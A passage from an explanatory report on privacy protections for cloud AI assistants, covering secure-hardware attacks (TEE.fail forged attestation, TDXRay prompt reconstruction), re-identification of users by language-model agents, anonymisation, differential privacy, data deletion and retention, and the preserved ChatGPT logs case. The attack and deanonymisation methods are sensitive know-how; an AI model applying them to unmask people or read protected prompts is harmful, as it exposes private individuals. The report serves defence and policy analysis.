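It is unclear how many of these problems Google has fixed. The report marks all 11 as "Reported". Google said it was working on the two overload problems, and NCC Group understood that it was designing a fix for the connection record. Google replied that the service's many users already make requests hard to match by timing, and NCC Group understood that a further defence was in development. Google said it had fixed one problem outside the 11 findings, in a tool for auditors that could display false information as valid.

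NCC Group concluded that the design strongly protects against malicious insiders, and that outsiders would not get the data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose it. The review is good evidence that a single rogue administrator would struggle to read Dan's request. It is much less reassuring to someone who doesn't trust Google itself, because at the time only Google and auditors it allowed in could verify the running software.

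The consultants also noted that the service did not pad messages to a standard length, so an observer could estimate the length of a request and its reply. If the phone summarises emails or calls immediately, the time of a request can reveal when someone received one. The assistant's maker could pad messages and delay summaries that aren't urgent.

### TEE.fail and forged attestation

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the secure hardware in Intel and AMD servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, describe a device that records the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They built it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, whereas earlier research had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000.

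The recorded data are encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produce the same ciphertext. An attacker who sees a ciphertext repeat knows that the data have repeated too. If the attacker also knows which values the software is likely to store there, they may be able to infer a secret from these repetitions without breaking the encryption.

The researchers used this weakness to extract an attestation key from an Intel server with all its security updates. With that key, they could sign false statements about any machine. They also used a statement from a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation check while running GPU software without any protection. On AMD's newer processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

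The attack requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system. This stops most hackers, but not a dishonest data-centre operator, whom secure hardware is also supposed to guard against. A forged statement is also worse than a leak from one protected server. If a service relied only on Intel's attestation, every check by Dan's phone could succeed and the phone could still encrypt Priya's message to an unprotected computer.

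### TDXRay and reconstructed prompts

TDXRay, which Hornetz and colleagues prepared for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, needs no physical access to the server. The attacker controls the host, the software that starts and manages the server's virtual machines. A cloud provider normally has this control, and a hacker who broke into its systems might get it.

The attack targets the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. The tokeniser looks up each token in a large table. The host can't read the encrypted table, but it can detect which parts of memory the tokeniser uses. Because the attacker can learn the table's layout from a public copy of the software, the pattern of lookups reveals most of the words.

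The researchers tested the attack on 500 one-sentence questions. They measured how closely each reconstructed prompt matched the original:

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed ÷ length of the longer text)

Suppose the original text is "The biopsy is on Thursday" and the attacker recovers "The biopsy is on Tuesday". Correcting the recovered text takes two edits and the original has 25 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/25 = 92%, close to the average in the experiment. The attacker would have the day wrong but would still know about the biopsy.

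| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Invented user profiles that revealed complete card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |

These laboratory results come from two models with only 1 billion weights each, running on the server's main processor in a virtual machine that handled one prompt at a time. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had already located the tokeniser's table in memory, a step that took about six hours for Llama. A commercial service that uses different software and processes many requests at once might be harder to attack.

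A larger model on a GPU would not necessarily be safer, though. Hornetz and colleagues point out that tokenisation happens on the main processor before the GPU starts work, so the GPU's protection doesn't stop this leak. They tested only Intel TDX, which Apple uses on Google Cloud. Apple's own chips and the AMD hardware in Google's Private AI Compute would require different attacks, although other researchers have demonstrated related attacks on AMD's technology.

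### How the companies respond

The chip makers don't promise to prevent these attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Hornetz and colleagues note that Intel also excludes the kind of indirect leak that TDXRay uses and leaves software developers to deal with it.

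This position is consistent, since both companies tell customers what their chips do not protect against. But that disclosure is less useful to Dan, who would hear only that the assistant uses secure hardware. The assistant's maker should tell users about these exclusions and explain what else protects their messages.

Physical controls can make TEE.fail much harder to carry out. An attacker may be able to buy the equipment for $1,000, but would also have to get it into a guarded data centre and attach it to the right server unnoticed. Chuang and colleagues say that some services now verify that a server is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only particular processors known to be in one. These checks matter because Intel told the researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

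Software can close the leak that TDXRay exploits. Hornetz and colleagues redesigned the tokeniser's table so that the host sees the same pattern of memory use for every lookup. This made lookups 53 to 369 times slower, but each still took only microseconds. At 5 microseconds per token, a 1,000-token prompt would take an extra 5 milliseconds. But the new table doesn't protect other parts of the software, and the researchers think a similar attack could recover the model's replies.

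The researchers told Apple, Google, Meta and several other companies about TDXRay in November 2025. Neither Apple nor Google names TDXRay or TEE.fail in its public descriptions of these services, but some of their measures address the same weaknesses.

In June 2026 Apple wrote that it does "not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" to stop attacks from outside the virtual machine, including indirect leaks. It also applies its rules on transparency and staff access to the host software, so an altered host like the one in TDXRay should fail attestation. Using two independent vendors should also help against forged statements, because an attacker with a stolen Intel key would still have to defeat the other vendor's check.

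Google says that its data-centre security keeps attackers out, that its servers resist physical attempts to copy data, and that its relays make it hard to single out one user. These measures make TEE.fail harder for an outsider to carry out, but Google still controls the servers and the guards. In these descriptions, neither company says whether it has redesigned its tokeniser.

### Speed and price

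Secure hardware slows processing modestly, but estimates vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that an Nvidia H100 processed 4% to 8% less text per second with the protection on. The slowdown shrank with larger batches and longer inputs.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses on Google Cloud. Throughput fell by 15.0% for a model with 7 billion weights and 17.5% for one with 30 billion. They report these differences as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed instead of the original speed.

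Users also waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer for the first token, but these figures are weak evidence of the delay in normal use. In the test of the smaller model, the researchers sent ten requests per second to a server that could answer only about 1.5, so most of the wait was probably time spent in a growing queue.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a performance loss of 1% to 3% on Nvidia's newer B200 with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine and explain what causes the slowdown.

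A GPU receives its work as many small commands, and the protection adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In one test, a program that sent 181 commands per step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. Combining the commands into a single package reduced the slowdown to 4%. A company that measures a large slowdown should therefore check its software before the hardware. Training on eight GPUs still lost 10% to 13% of its speed, because the GPUs have to encrypt the data they exchange.

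In tests by Wang and colleagues, a server running the smaller model generated 1,459 tokens per second without protection and 1,239 with it. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour in either mode, a million 80-token summaries would cost roughly $46 without protection and $54 with it. At the speeds reported for homomorphic encryption with a model of similar size, the same summaries would cost between $6 million and $21 million.

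| | Ordinary server | Secure hardware | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is readable | Server memory, and often logs and storage | The protected part of the server | Only the phone |
| Main parties that must be trustworthy | The provider and its administrators | Chip makers, software approvers and data-centre operators | The maker of the phone's software |
| Processor cost of a million summaries | $46 | $54 | $6 million to $21 million |

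Article 25(1) of the GDPR allows for cost, so the price of encrypted summaries might be a good reason to reject homomorphic encryption. But an extra $8 per million summaries is a very weak reason to reject secure hardware. The maker would also have to pay for engineering, security reviews and spare capacity, though it could spread those costs across all its users.

### Choosing secure hardware for the assistant

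The assistant's maker can rent secure hardware instead of building its own. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes open-source tools from Google that check a server's attestation and encrypt the prompts sent to it. For one of its services, Google also lets customers have Intel check the attestation, so they don't have to rely on Google's own verification.

Renting still requires trust in the maker, which would write and approve the software that reads the messages. The maker could publish every version before phones accept it, whereas Apple's original plan allowed a delay of up to 90 days. It could also pay for a review that covers the phone app and the server together, which NCC Group's review of Google's system did not.

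The phone should still select and redact the text before sending it. If someone discovers another leak like TDXRay, a request containing only two of Priya's messages, without her name, will expose much less than one containing the whole conversation.

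## Anonymising stored data and adding noise

Secure hardware can protect a message while a server processes it, but the assistant's maker may want to keep some data afterwards, for instance to learn why users reject drafts. It could pseudonymise the records by replacing Dan's name and account number with a random code, while keeping the table that links the two. Or it could try to anonymise the records, changing them so that nobody can identify the people in them by means reasonably likely to be used. The GDPR still applies to pseudonymised records that the maker holds, but not to anonymous ones, so companies have a strong incentive to call their data anonymous.

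### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose the maker publishes usage records from a district of 20,000 people, without names but with each person's date of birth and sex. Over 80 years of birth dates, there are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations. If residents were spread evenly across them, the chance that nobody else shared a particular resident's combination would be:

(1 − 1/58,400)^19,999 ≈ 0.71

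About 71% of residents would be unique, and anyone who knew a neighbour's birthday could probably find that neighbour's record. The real share would be somewhat lower because ages are not spread evenly.

Publishing only the year of birth and sex would leave 160 combinations, each shared by 125 people on average. Every extra column splits these groups further. If the records also showed which of 20 phone models each person used, the average group would shrink to about six people.

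Researchers have known about this problem for decades. In 2000 Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to identify 87% of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, and a 2013 study of mobile phone data found that four places and times singled out 95% of people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) points out that such attacks needed either structured data or hours of skilled work, which protected most people who wrote under a pseudonym.

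### Re-identification with language models

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models remove that protection. They collected posts from 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An AI agent then tried to identify each person by searching the web.

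The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for 86. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These people had never hidden their identities, so they were probably easier to find than someone who takes care to stay anonymous.

In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The software picked the 100 most similar accounts for each profile. One language model then chose the best candidate, or none, and another rated how certain the match was. When the researchers set the certainty threshold so that 99% of accepted matches were correct, the method found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

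People who wrote more were easier to identify. When the researchers matched two sets of film discussions by the same Reddit users, they identified 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

False matches become more common when few of the people in a log are among the candidates. The share of matches that are correct is:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

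Here π is the share of people who have a true match among the candidates. T is the share of those people whom the attack matches correctly, and W is the share it matches to someone else. F is the share of people without a true match whom the attack matches to someone anyway. Suppose T is 50%, and W and F are both 1%. If everyone has a true match, 98% of the attack's matches are correct. If only one person in a hundred has one, the figure falls to 33%.

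An attacker can respond by accepting only the most certain matches. In another Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a true match, an attack could find about 9% of those people with 90% of its matches correct. Wrong matches can also do harm. If an agent attributes Priya's message to another teacher, that teacher may have to explain that she never had a biopsy.

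### Stored chat logs

Similar attacks work on conversations with AI systems. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some personal details. Lermen and colleagues' agent proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists who had described past research, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Scientists are easier to find because a description of a project can lead to a published paper. Neither team could confirm its matches with the people interviewed.

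A provider has an advantage over outsiders in identifying anonymous users because it may already hold conversations from the same people under their real names. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) simulates a provider that has older conversations from known users and tries to recognise the same users in newer, anonymous ones by looking for the closest match in meaning.

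The provider recognised roughly 50% to 75% of the known users of coding agents from at least one conversation, and up to about 10% of the known users of a general chatbot. At these settings, it also mistook 10% of new users for known ones. This makes the chatbot result less alarming, because in a log with 1,000 known users and 1,000 new ones, the provider would correctly recognise up to about 100 people and wrongly accept about 100 others. The result for coding agents is much stronger, but it is based on only about 30 known users.

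This weakens the protection that relays and anonymous tokens give the phone. Even if the provider can't see who sent a request, it may recognise Dan from his usual topics and way of writing.

### Defences against re-identification

The most common defence is software that finds and masks names, places and dates. Wen and Li tested it on 143 artificial interviews based on real people, each of whom at least one AI system could identify before masking. Masking reduced the average success rate of 12 systems from 75.1% to 62.0%, but 85.3% of the people were still identifiable by at least one system. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced the average to 34.2%, but some systems treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

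*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a more promising method called AURA. An agent with web search first looks for details that could identify the person, including unusual ones that a standard list would miss. A language model masks those details, writes several possible replacements and chooses the safest version that meets its criteria. "My Year 4 class at Hillside" might become "a class at a local school".

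The researchers tried AURA on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an earlier attack had already linked to specific people. The ranges in the middle column cover three attacking models:

| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard masking of names and places | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
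| Earlier anonymiser using repeated rewriting | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, adapted to each interview | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |

AURA was clearly better than standard masking at preventing re-identification, but it removed about a quarter of the information that made the interviews useful. It also offers no guarantee against stronger future models. Pham and colleagues tested two simpler tools, one that standardised writing style and one that replaced names and removed stylistic quirks. Neither made much difference, partly because a provider needs to link only one conversation to recognise a user. Li and colleagues tested interviews individually, so their results don't show how well AURA would protect someone with hundreds of stored chats.

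### When the law treats data as anonymous

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), still in draft, treat data as anonymous if no person has a unique combination of values in the data, nobody can link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody can use the data to infer something specific and meaningful about an individual. Data that fail any of these three tests need further analysis, but may still be anonymous.

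Whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it. The EU Court of Justice confirmed this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about pseudonymised comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. Pseudonymised records that the assistant's maker gave to an independent research institute might be anonymous for the institute but personal for the maker. A contractor that processed the records on the maker's behalf would also have to treat them as personal data. The EDPB warns that a contract forbidding re-identification can only supplement technical measures.

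An organisation can treat data as anonymous if identifying anyone would take disproportionate time, money and labour. An attack that costs at most $4 per person makes this claim much harder to defend, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the effort further. A log of complete conversations would rarely pass the tests for anonymity, though a table of monthly totals still could.

When it is unclear whether an inference about someone comes from that person's data, the EDPB suggests producing the results with and without their records. If Priya's employer could draw the same conclusion about her from both versions, it comes from general knowledge. Differential privacy applies this comparison to everyone in a dataset, setting a mathematical limit on how much any one person's records can change the probability of a given result.

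### Differential privacy and epsilon

In differential privacy, the method M that produces a published result has to include some randomness. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results S, it must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Pr means probability, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. With an epsilon of 0, the person's data could not affect the result, and the result would be useless. A higher epsilon allows more accurate results but weakens privacy.

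Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that Priya's data are in a dataset. The table shows how far a published result could raise that estimate:

| Epsilon | Largest ratio between the probabilities | Highest possible estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows about Priya and however powerful future AI systems become. No method of masking names can guarantee this. But the limit doesn't stop people from learning general facts that also apply to her. If a study finds that most teachers use the assistant on Sunday evenings, a colleague can guess that Priya does too, whether or not she took part.

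Each new release further weakens the privacy guarantee. The simplest accounting method adds the epsilons together, so 12 monthly reports with an epsilon of 1 each could have a total epsilon of 12. A company should therefore set a limit on the total epsilon in advance.

The company also has to decide what unit of data the guarantee protects. *CALLIOPE* (2026), a system for summarising how people use AI, defines privacy by comparing datasets that differ by a single document. If Dan has 50 conversations in the log and each counts as a document, an epsilon of 1 per document only guarantees an epsilon of 50 for Dan. Comparing two products therefore requires knowing whether each stated epsilon covers a message, a conversation or a person.

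### Noise on the phone or at the collector

A company can have each user's phone add noise to the answer before sending it, or it can collect the true answers and add noise to the total. Suppose the company asks 10,000 users whether a draft has ever revealed something they wanted to keep private, and chooses an epsilon of 1.

With randomised response, the phone sends the true answer with probability e/(1 + e), or 73.1%, and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" from Dan's phone might be false, so it proves little about him. The maker can still estimate the true share of users who would answer "yes":

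estimated share = (reported share − 0.269) ÷ 0.462

If 30% of users would truthfully answer "yes", about 40.8% of the phones will report "yes", and the formula turns this back into 30%. The standard error that the noise adds is:

√(0.731 × 0.269 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 0.462 ≈ 0.0096, or 0.96 percentage points

If the maker collects the true answers instead, it can add one random number to the total. One person can change the total by at most 1, so the maker can draw that number from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 people out of 10,000 when ε is 1.

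| | Noise added on the phone | Noise added by the collector |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error from the noise | 0.96 percentage points | 0.014 percentage points |
| Users needed for an error of 0.014 points | About 46 million | 10,000 |
| Who has the true answers | Each user's phone | The collector |
| What users must trust | The app | The app, and the collector's staff, security and promise to add noise |

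The collector's method is 68 times more accurate, but the difference doesn't always matter. If the 10,000 users are a random sample from a much larger group, chance alone gives an error of about 0.46 percentage points when the true share is 30%. Adding the noise brings the error to about 0.46 points for the collector's method and 1.06 for the phones'. With either method, the maker would see that the problem is common, so it has little reason to collect the true answers.

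Noise added on the phones hides rare problems. If only 50 of the 10,000 users have had a certain problem, the error is about 96 people, almost twice the true count. If the collector adds the noise instead, the error is only one or two people.

Asking the same question repeatedly can also reveal the true answer. If Dan's phone drew a new random answer every day for 30 days, the more frequent answer would be the true one over 99% of the time. To prevent this, the phone should save its first noisy answer and send it each time.

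The maker can reduce the trade-off between accuracy and trust with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates in federated learning. Each phone adds a small share of the noise, and the server can recover only the noisy total. This can be nearly as accurate as having the collector add the noise, if enough other phones follow the protocol.

### Finding common topics in conversations

Counting answers is simple, but the maker may not know what to ask. It could have a language model read rejected drafts and summarise the common complaints. As *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains, one conversation can have unlimited influence on such a summary, so a summary of health questions could mention a detail that only Priya wrote.

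*Urania* (2025) presents a differentially private alternative. It groups similar conversations with a method that includes noise, then counts keywords in each group and adds noise to the counts. A language model receives only the most common keywords and writes the summary from them. If "appointment" appears in 400 rejected drafts and "parrot" in one, a little noise hardly affects the count for "appointment", and "parrot" is very unlikely to reach the summary.

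This method suits a company that wants to know what thousands of people struggle with. An engineer can't use it to see the exact draft that went wrong, and the company still has to process the original conversations to count the keywords.

### Training a model with differential privacy

Developers can also limit how much any one example changes a model's weights. In ordinary training, one unusual message can have a large effect. The usual private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), changes each training step as follows:

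1. The software computes a separate gradient for every example in a batch.
2. It shortens, or "clips", any gradient longer than a fixed limit, C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the sum and divides the result by the batch size.
4. It updates the weights and adds the privacy loss from this step to a running total. Training stops before the total exceeds the budget.

The clipping rule is:

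clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C ÷ length of the gradient)

A gradient of (3, 4) has a length of 5. With a limit of 1, the software scales it down to (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction but has less influence.

Large batches help because the noise stays the same size while the number of examples grows. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.614 × C, dividing it by a batch size of 500 leaves 0.0012 × C, and dividing it by 518,000 leaves about a thousandth of that.

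*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that Google trained this way from the start, with this noise level and an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of the dataset. The extra protection therefore requires a lot of computing power even for a small model.

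The resulting model is much weaker than an ordinary one of the same size:

| Model | Easy science questions | Choosing how a text continues | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 51.8% | 39.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights, no differential privacy | 71.3% | 61.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, no differential privacy | 51.1% | 47.9% | 6.0% |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its privacy protection may not explain the whole gap between it and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older design. Google tested about a million training samples and found no sign that the model had memorised any of them.

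VaultGemma's guarantee, an epsilon of at most 2, applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens separately, so the model can still learn a fact about someone if it appears in hundreds of sequences. The guarantee also allows a tiny probability, called delta, that the limit doesn't hold.

An option that requires less computation is to start with a model trained on public text and use differential privacy only to fine-tune it on private data. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that fine-tuning code models this way took more time and energy, but the increase was not statistically significant. The comparison included too few models to rule out a substantial increase. Cummings and colleagues warn that handling every example's gradient separately can prevent software from using AI chips efficiently, although better software can avoid much of the slowdown.

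The choice of public text also matters. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) used a small amount of the privacy budget to find the public sources most similar to the private data. On one task, this reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 13% at an epsilon of 1. Without that selection, raising epsilon to 5 barely helped. The researchers fine-tuned only the last two layers and the output layer because their processors lacked the memory to train more.

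In the assistant, private fine-tuning makes the most sense for the small model that flags requests. The maker could start with a public model and fine-tune it on corrections from many users. The privacy guarantee would cover those corrections, but not any personal data in the public model's training text.

### Synthetic data

The maker might want to share realistic messages with outside researchers. It could train a generator on users' messages and publish only its artificial output, but the generator may have memorised some real messages. If only one user's messages mention a teacher at Hillside who keeps a parrot, a researcher could ask for a message from such a teacher and get one about a biopsy. The EDPB's draft treats this as a possible failure of its third test, because the researcher has used what they know about Priya to learn something new.

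Training the generator with differential privacy limits this risk. The maker can then produce a million messages without further loss of privacy, as long as nobody uses the real data again. If staff keep only the artificial messages that most resemble real ones, their selection depends on the real data, so the original guarantee no longer covers it. The same problem arises if they put real messages in the generator's prompt as examples.

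Private synthetic data work best for common patterns, because the noise hides details that occur in only a few people's messages, including harmless details such as an unusual dialect. When the maker tests its system on such a dialect, these data therefore can't replace messages from paid speakers.

### Answering one identified user

Differential privacy works when a result summarises many people and no single person matters much. Dan's request is the opposite, because a good reply to Priya must depend on what she wrote. If the assistant applied differential privacy with an epsilon of 1 to her whole message, it would have to produce any given reply with a similar probability whether she had written about a biopsy or a birthday party.

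Li and colleagues also tested a tool that rewrites text one token at a time with differential privacy, and found the same conflict. At an epsilon of 10 per token, the attackers identified nobody, but none of the useful information survived. At 140 per token, which is too high to give any meaningful mathematical protection, 59.3% of the information survived and the attackers identified between 4 and 10 of the 53 people.

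Cummings and colleagues list other tasks that need exact individual data, such as finding outliers and tracing contacts during a pandemic. For the assistant, the division would look like this:

| Task | Is differential privacy suitable? |
|---|---|
| Estimate how many users accept drafts | Yes, with noise added on the phone |
| Measure a rare fault | Yes, with secure aggregation or a trusted collector |
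| Find common reasons for rejecting drafts | Yes, with noisy keyword counts |
| Improve the model that flags requests | Yes, if enough users contribute |
| Investigate one user's crash | No, because the engineer needs that user's report |
| Block an account that sends spam | No, because the maker must identify the account |
| Draft Dan's reply to Priya | No, because the reply depends on her message |

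Adding noise to a published result also leaves the original records unchanged. If the maker publishes a noisy summary of rejected drafts but keeps the drafts, a thief can still read them all.

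## Deleting data and removing its influence from trained models

The maker can protect the rejected drafts from thieves by deleting them, provided it can find every copy. The law may also require it to delete them. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people require a controller to erase their data in many circumstances, and Article 19 requires the controller to tell anyone it passed the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

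### Where the copies are

Suppose Dan deletes the conversation in which Priya mentioned her biopsy. In the simplest cloud design, the message could survive in seven places:

| Copy | Why it exists | What deletion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Live record | Dan can reread old summaries | Removing the message, its summary and any search index entries |
| Logs | Engineers investigate faults | A short expiry date, because engineers can rarely search logs by user |
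| Backups | The maker can recover from a failure | Waiting for the backup to expire, or destroying its key |
| Reviewers' copies | People check or label examples | A reference that links each copy to the original |
| Suppliers' copies | Another company runs the model or analyses crashes | A contract, and confirmation that the supplier has deleted the text |
| Training set | Developers plan to train on it | Removing it from every saved version |
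| Model | Developers have already trained on it | Retraining or unlearning |

Engineers seldom edit backups, because a mistake could ruin the only good copy. If the maker keeps each backup for 35 days, Dan's message can remain for 35 days after he asks for its deletion, and restoring an old backup would bring it back. The maker needs a list of deletions to repeat after every restoration. It could also encrypt each user's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. A plain-text copy in a reviewer's spreadsheet would still be readable.

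Removing identifying details from data can make it harder to delete. If a reviewer's copy of a chat no longer carries the user's account number, the developer may be unable to find that copy when the user deletes the original. In 2025, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Hub* told users that the company kept chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, disconnected from users' accounts, even if users deleted the chats.

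Priya is less likely than Dan to get her message erased, because she has no account with the maker and her message is in Dan's. To honour a request from her, the maker would have to search other people's conversations for a message that may not contain her name.

### The Alexa and Drizly cases

In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and the Department of Justice accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely by default. According to their complaint, when parents asked Amazon to delete a recording, it sometimes deleted the audio but kept the written transcript. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. It also accepted an order that bars it from using voice and location data to create or improve products after a user has asked Amazon to delete them.

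Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, kept data it didn't need. In 2020 an intruder got into an executive's account on the site where Drizly stored its code, found credentials for Drizly's systems there, and took the personal data of about 2.5 million people. The FTC's order, which became final in January 2023, required Drizly to destroy the data it didn't need and publish a schedule for deleting the rest. It also requires the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security programme at any future company he runs that collects data on more than a set number of people.

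The FTC has sometimes also required companies to delete models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The threat of such an order is a strong deterrent for a company that might otherwise train on data before asking permission. Deletion is easier to enforce for a small specialised model than for one that supports hundreds of products.

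### What large assistants keep, and how the terms can change

The next table compares the terms for personal accounts, based on OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and the Google page already mentioned.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | If the user allows it | Yes, while the activity setting is on |
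| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with the setting off |
| Main exceptions | Legal and security reasons | Five years for feedback on answers | Three years for chats that reviewers have seen |

Turning off training in ChatGPT doesn't change how long OpenAI stores chats that remain in the account, whereas in Claude the training choice also determines how long Anthropic keeps the data. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic's 2025 terms did not apply to business customers.

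Anthropic introduced its five-year retention period on 28 August 2025. Until then it had not generally trained on consumer chats, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* records that an earlier revision had set the default retention period at 30 days. Existing users had until 8 October to accept the new terms, and after that they had to choose a training setting to keep using Claude. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training that was already on. Someone who clicked "Accept" without reading would have agreed to both the new terms and training, which is the opposite of privacy as the default.

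The change applied only to new or resumed chats, which limited its effect on data that people had already given. But people could bring an old conversation under the new terms without meaning to. If Dan had discussed Priya's illness with Claude in June 2025 and added one question in November, the new terms would have applied to the resumed chat. Anthropic promised not to use deleted conversations for future training, but ICAI notes that users can't withdraw data that Anthropic has already used.

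Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists seven sets of changes between December 2024 and July 2026, several of them minor. The knowledge of a user who read the policy only once would soon be out of date. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly loosening their terms, especially for data they already held, could be unfair or deceptive. The warning doesn't apply well to Anthropic, because it told its users openly.

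### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court can order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. In the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve the output logs it would otherwise delete and to store them separately. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan write in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that the order included logs that users had asked OpenAI to delete and logs that privacy laws required it to erase. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence.

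The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that it also covered temporary chats. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never logs prompts or answers, were exempt. The order required OpenAI to keep records it already had, but not to start recording these customers' conversations.

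OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It still had to keep the other data it had already set aside, along with future output from certain accounts. In October 2025 OpenAI said the stored material dated from April to September. It starts in April probably because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to delete a chat, so some chats that users deleted in April still existed when the order arrived. OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could access this material, and that it would not hand it to the newspapers "at this time".

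The newspapers did obtain other conversations. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), they first asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI proposed 20 million with identifying details removed. The sample came from the tens of billions of logs OpenAI kept in the ordinary course of business. In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Judge Wang rejected this on 7 November and ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample, partly because unrelated chats could help OpenAI argue that its use of the articles was fair. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against relevance (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

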